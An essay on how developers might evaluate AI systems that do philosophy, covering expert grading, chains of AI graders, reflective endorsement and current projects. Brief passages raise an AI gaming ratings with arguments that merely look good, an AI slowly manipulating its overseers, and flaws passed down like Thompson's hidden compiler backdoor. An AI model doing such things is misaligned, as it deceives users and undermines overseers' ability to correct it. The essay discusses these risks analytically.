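Wei Dai objects in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that developers who don't first understand how philosophers reason couldn't know whether a copy of one would eventually reach different answers from the original. Hilary Putnam's career shows how this could happen. He helped to found functionalism in the 1960s and was attacking it by the late 1980s. A model trained on his early papers might have imitated them perfectly and still been defending functionalism in 1988. Comparing the two wouldn't settle whether the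 copy had gone astray or, as a functionalist would say, Putnam had.

Developers could run a partial check of philosophical competence by training a model only on text from before 1963 and seeing whether it finds counterexamples like Gettier's. Success would be impressive, but the check works only for discoveries people have already made.

Developers would also have to choose whom to copy. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Wei Dai asks how they would know which philosophers to emulate, given that humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy. As evidence, he cites the large number of professional philosophers who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But this counts against the professionals only if taking both boxes is a mistake. A causal decision theorist could cite the same figures as evidence that professionals are quite good at recognising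 good reasoning. Wei Dai is testing the experts on a case he finds clear, as Chisholm would recommend, but people who favour taking both boxes would reject his answer to it.

He also worries that a model might learn to do good philosophy from its training text and then stop doing so when developers train it on ratings, because the ratings reward arguments that look good to users.

### Marking what you couldn't write

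Developers could instead let a model write without restrictions and have philosophers grade the results. Academic philosophy already depends on this kind of expert judgment. As Daily Nous points out, publication in a leading journal is evidence that a paper underwent rigorous review and that several experts judged it worthy.

The approach is promising because people can often recognise work that they couldn't have produced. Bentham's Bulldog observes that recognising Derek Parfit's philosophy as very good is easier than writing philosophy at his level. In *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, the blogger philosophybear reports being much better at grading genius than at producing it, "from chess to poetry". The same post proposes having an AI system mark the entries in an essay contest and comparing its marks with the actual scores. That would show whether the system can predict what readers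 admire, though readers can admire a bad argument.

Chess is a less encouraging example than it looks, because checking that a move is the best one is as much work as finding it. You have to rule out every alternative, which means considering the opponent's replies, your replies to those, and so on. A completed sudoku, by contrast, takes a minute to check even if it took an hour to solve. Mathematicians have proved that for chess on boards of any size, the time a computer needs to work out who can win grows exponentially with the size of the board in the worst case.

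A philosophical position may be similar. It is defensible if, for every objection, there is a good reply that survives every further objection. With ten possible responses at each turn, even a six-turn exchange can go a million different ways.

Some brilliant chess moves are easy to check. If a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in three, an average player can follow the line once someone points it out. Similarly, readers of Gettier's paper could confirm in ten minutes that Smith has a justified true belief, and then ask themselves whether he has knowledge. The claim that Kant's moral theory is better than its rivals is harder to check, like the claim that a quiet opening move is the best on the board. Experts should therefore be better at grading counterexamples and fallacies than whole positions, and a model trained on their grades would get its most reliable feedback on the smaller tasks.

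Markers can also penalise good work for being strange. A podcast from Forethought raises the concern that selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. Around 1785, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote a long argument that the law shouldn't punish sex between men, but he didn't publish it. If an AI had produced the same argument then, a panel of Bentham's contemporaries would probably have concluded that the AI was faulty.

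### Letting each generation mark the next

Human experts can grade only what they understand, so Bentham's Bulldog describes an "escalating ladder" in which philosophers grade AI systems until the systems are somewhat better than the philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that.

The ladder depends on each generation being able to judge work better than its own. If graders can reliably judge work up to 10% better than anything they could write, each generation can be 10% better than the last, and the tenth will be about 2.6 times as good as the humans who started. But if the margin halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the systems will never be more than about 21% better than those humans. These figures are invented, and nobody has a scale for measuring philosophical skill this way. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the margin might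 eventually disappear but would be surprised if it did so abruptly.

Mistakes could also pass from one generation to the next. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggests that philosophers can escape circles like Chisholm's by using early versions of a theory to make better ones, much as programmers use an old compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) to build a new one. This works very well for compilers. But in 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a master password to the program that handles logins. It also added the same trick to every new compiler built with it, and reading the new compiler's source code would not reveal it.

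A series of graders could pass on a flaw in the same way. If the first philosophers slightly overrate essays that sound confident, the systems they approve may learn to do the same, and no later grader would have a reason to object.

Bentham's Bulldog recommends that graders assess the quality of the reasoning rather than whether they agree with the conclusion. They could still treat a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, as a sign that the reasoning failed. But graders will disagree about which conclusions are that wrong. Some philosophers think that there are no tables, and others would fail any system that said so. The ideal follower of Kant might also be exactly as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian. The ladder would then produce excellent advocates for both theories without settling which is correct. Bentham's Bulldog recognises this possibility and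 suggests comparing several ladders, though agreement between them would be weak evidence if they all started from the same philosophers.

Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for the podcast, doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. Developers could test it on a small scale by having first-year students do the first round of marking, letting the systems climb a few rungs by themselves, and then asking professors whether the last system is better than the first. If the last system had only become more impressive to first-year students, developers would have a strong reason not to start a ladder from the professors.

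### What humans would endorse on reflection

Carlsmith avoids needing a theory of correct philosophy by aiming at human-like philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. In his example, there may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, but we may still care whether an AI system extends them the way we would.

This makes the standard a fact about people. But nobody can check that fact, because the reflection hasn't happened and the standard doesn't specify who reflects or for how long. Wei Dai imagines a concrete version in his comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. The best philosophers and AI researchers would work in a safe place without deadlines, and would hand questions over to other reasoning processes only when they chose to. He says the organisers would first have to find good rules for how members deal with each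 other, which he doesn't think would be hugely difficult. Deciding who gets in would probably be harder.

The standard is also circular. If an AI system chooses which arguments people hear, and in what order, until they endorse its conclusions, that shouldn't count as reflection, because the system has manipulated them. To rule this out, developers need to know what manipulation is, and manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a concept that people don't yet understand well enough. Developers can exclude obvious cases, such as threats and lies, but they can't yet say whether a perfectly timed emotional story is also manipulation.

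Developers could test a modest version of the standard by asking a model to predict what a group of people will say about a new case after discussing it for a week, then holding the discussion and comparing the prediction with what they say. This would measure how well the model predicts the conclusions people reach after a week of reflection, which might differ a good deal from those that a century of reflection would produce.

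Wei Dai objects that developers would have to impose one philosophical tradition or somehow reproduce them all. This objection applies to every substitute, because someone has to pick the examples or the graders. Carlsmith had already raised the problem in his essay, where he compares "whose version of philosophy?" with the question of whose wishes an AI system should follow. He doesn't take a strong stand on either question, beyond assuming that the answer is some human or group of humans. That is reasonable for someone studying how to get a system to follow any chosen standard, but it leaves the choice to whoever builds the system.

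Sometimes people don't have to choose a single standard. New Jersey's law allows doctors to declare a patient dead when the brain has permanently stopped working, but not if this would violate the patient's religious beliefs. An AI system advising hospitals there could follow both standards. It couldn't do that for a question that needs one answer for everyone, such as whether to give AI systems legal rights.

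Carlsmith also thinks people who worry about philosophy in AI often demand too much. He writes that "we don't need to know the full path, or where it leads", as long as we take the next few steps well. These are to build systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use them to help with the harder philosophical questions. Nobody needs a sophisticated theory to see that an AI system shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives, and a system that is unsure about a philosophical question can often ask.

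This is a good reply to anyone who wants to solve philosophy before building anything. It works best when people can notice a mistake and correct it later. Someone will complain if an AI system misclassifies a hot dog, but people may not notice if the system they supervise is slowly manipulating them, and they would then judge the next steps badly. Carlsmith says that manipulation can't wait, because even the systems people use for further research will be able to manipulate them. So at least one of the next steps depends on some of the philosophy he hoped to postpone.

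### Dividing up the world

Other writers have tried to supply the missing criterion. One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* proposes that an answer is good if, after enough reflection, it seems intuitive, logically consistent and free of unnecessary assumptions. Another replies that intuitions vary, which is one reason philosophers don't converge. Boris, who consistently believes that every lie is wrong, would judge that his own view meets the criterion. A third commenter says that good philosophy should make people stronger and more capable, for instance at building organisations that last, but a successful cult leader can do that with a terrible philosophy.

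The most developed attempt comes from Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*. The essay won $6,000 in a competition with 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Ruthenis thinks that the central skill in philosophy is finding a good way to divide up some part of the world, so that people can study the pieces separately. Chemists, for example, divide their subject into atoms, molecules and reactions. A division like this should have three features:

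- **Compactness.** It uses far fewer concepts than a full description would.
- **Accuracy.** People can use it to make fairly good predictions.
- **Comprehensiveness.** It works for nearly everything in the area, not just for the examples that suggested it.

The phlogiston theory failed the last of these tests. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, which explained why wood gets lighter as it burns. But metals get heavier, so phlogiston in metals had to have negative weight. The theory's supporters kept adjusting it after each experiment and rarely predicted a result.

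Ruthenis borrows a mathematical version from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about some part of the world, and let H be a summary of what they have in common. H is a good summary if, once you know it, the other details tell you almost nothing more about any one of them:

P(Lᵢ | H, all the other details) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H)

Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and you think both equally likely. Before any tosses, the probability of heads on the second toss is 50%. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 82%, because the coin is now probably the one that favours heads. But if you already know that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the probability is 90% whatever happened on the first toss. H is the coin's bias in this example, and anyone who knows it can study each toss separately.

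On this account, philosophical reasoning is finding H, while working out the consequences of a known H is ordinary reasoning, however clever. This explains why physics and psychology became separate from philosophy once people found workable ways to divide up their subjects. It also gives developers something to measure, since they can check predictions.

The measurement doesn't apply to much of what philosophers now do. Suppose an epistemologist divides justification into evidential support and reliability. The division is compact, but it is unclear what it should predict. It might predict which beliefs people will call justified, and a survey could test that, but people's verdicts might be wrong. The account also leaves out some good philosophy. Gettier, for example, showed that an old definition of knowledge fails, but he didn't offer a new one.

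Ruthenis also notes that, in ethics, someone who sums up a society's values has to decide whose values to include, and may want to leave out those of violent criminals. Ruthenis treats this as a decision about the data, after which the method proceeds as usual. But a philosopher who argues that animals matter is disputing this kind of decision, so the method starts only after people have settled one of the hardest questions.

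He also takes disagreement about how to divide up a subject as a sign that none of the proposals is correct. The history of atoms suggests otherwise, since scientists disagreed about them for most of the nineteenth century and they turned out to exist.

### What current projects aim for

People who want AI systems to do philosophy can't wait for a theory of correct philosophy before judging the results. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, of the National University of Singapore, organised the competition for AI-generated essays that closed on 31 October 2026 to gauge AI's philosophical abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community", according to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*. Their announcement lists philosophers who will judge the entries but doesn't define a good essay. The results are due at the end of January 2027. Owen Cotton-Barratt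 gave criteria for the competition that Ruthenis entered, including whether an essay had good analysis or valuable new ideas, but the judges still had to decide what counted as good.

This approach is a form of particularism in which a panel makes the judgments. The judges include David Chalmers, who thinks that some disputes reach concepts nobody can explain further, and Herman Cappelen, who denies that philosophers rely on intuitions. They can agree on a winner without agreeing about the nature of philosophy, and if they do, that will be some evidence that people can recognise good philosophy without a shared theory of it.

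The results will be weaker evidence of how reliable the systems are. Each entrant could submit up to three essays, so someone could have generated a thousand and sent in the best three. A superb winner would then show that a system can occasionally write a superb essay and that the entrant can recognize one. The entrants' reports on their methods should help in judging reliability, and a separate $5,000 prize pool is set aside for creative ones.

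Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros set a more ambitious target in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*. They assumed that philosophy progresses when philosophers come to have more true representations of philosophical claims, or get closer to having them. Nobody can count the true representations without knowing which claims are true, but people can check some of the steps toward them, such as finding relevant literature or detecting errors in an argument. At the time, Clay and Ontiveros were considering only tools that help human philosophers.

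*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system under development that is meant to do philosophy itself. The goal is "philosophy on demand", fast enough to inform important decisions, such as how much authority an AI company should give a research system that helped design its own tests. Pensatura is supposed to produce an extremely well-justified answer, which draws on the best scholarship, addresses serious alternatives and claims no more than its grounds support. Aiming for justification rather than truth is sensible because people can examine an answer's grounds even when they can't check its conclusion.

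The prototype keeps a record of its arguments so that later inquiries can use or challenge them. Each argument lists its premises and includes a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, which can have its own grounds and objections. This should make it easier to find where an argument goes wrong, but it doesn't determine when to stop asking for further support. In 1895 Lewis Carroll imagined a tortoise who accepts the premises of an argument but asks for an extra premise saying that they support the conclusion, then another saying that all of those do, and so on forever. At some point a person or a machine has to judge that the support is good enough, and Pensatura's users would need a reason to trust that judgement.

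Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, introduces the post with doubts about treating philosophy as producing answers and about the drive for efficiency. Someone who thinks philosophy aims at understanding would want to know whether Pensatura's users understand their problem better afterwards, and a well-justified answer doesn't guarantee that.

Clay doesn't claim to have a finished standard. He asks philosophers to help formulate Pensatura's aims and investigate when its philosophy would count as a success. Pensatura already uses about 2 billion tokens a day, and he expects that to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. It may well produce more philosophy than anyone can read before philosophers have given him an answer.
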